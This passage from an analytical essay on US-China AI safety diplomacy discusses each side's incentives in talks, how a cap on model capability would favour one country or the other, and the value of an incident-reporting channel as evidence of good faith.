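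Some American arguments for the talks would strengthen Chinese suspicions. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have said talks on AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. This argument may help persuade a sceptical Congress, but it also gives Chinese negotiators good reason to say less.

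American sceptics fear the reverse. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which China says it is behind, wins concessions on that basis and comes out ahead, citing China's entry into the World Trade Organization as an example. Talks about AI could in theory work the same way, but so far neither country has slowed its work while they continue.

Which side a limit on AI favoured would depend on where the governments set it. If the limit lay between the abilities of the best Chinese and American models, and the United States kept its existing models, the American lead would become permanent. If it lay just above the best American models, China could catch up while American models barely improved. The gap is perhaps two or three months, which leaves little room for a limit that neither side would call unfair, but also means that neither would lose much by accepting one.

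The two governments can recognize a shared danger without trusting each other's motives. A state that might lose the race gains if its rival's engineers learn to test models properly, unless it considers the rival's victory at least as bad as an AI disaster. The case for an incident channel assumes even less, because both sides lose if they fight over an accident. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly of the National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two governments allow. China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder for either side to hold back.

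Many Chinese officials maintain that only American companies are trying to build AGI. If so, China can also argue that those companies are creating the danger and that the United States should be the one to stop. American officials can reply that China might have a secret project. But if it has none, it would give up very little by accepting a limit, and its willingness to accept inspection would be a good test of its claim.

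The 2026 record suggests that both governments now take loss of control more seriously than they did in Geneva. Xi himself has mentioned human control, and Trump has promised guardrails, but they risked or gave up almost nothing by making these statements. In a trust dilemma, each side needs evidence that the other would make real sacrifices to keep an agreement. A government would provide much better evidence if it used the new channel to report an embarrassing failure by one of its own companies before the other government discovered it.
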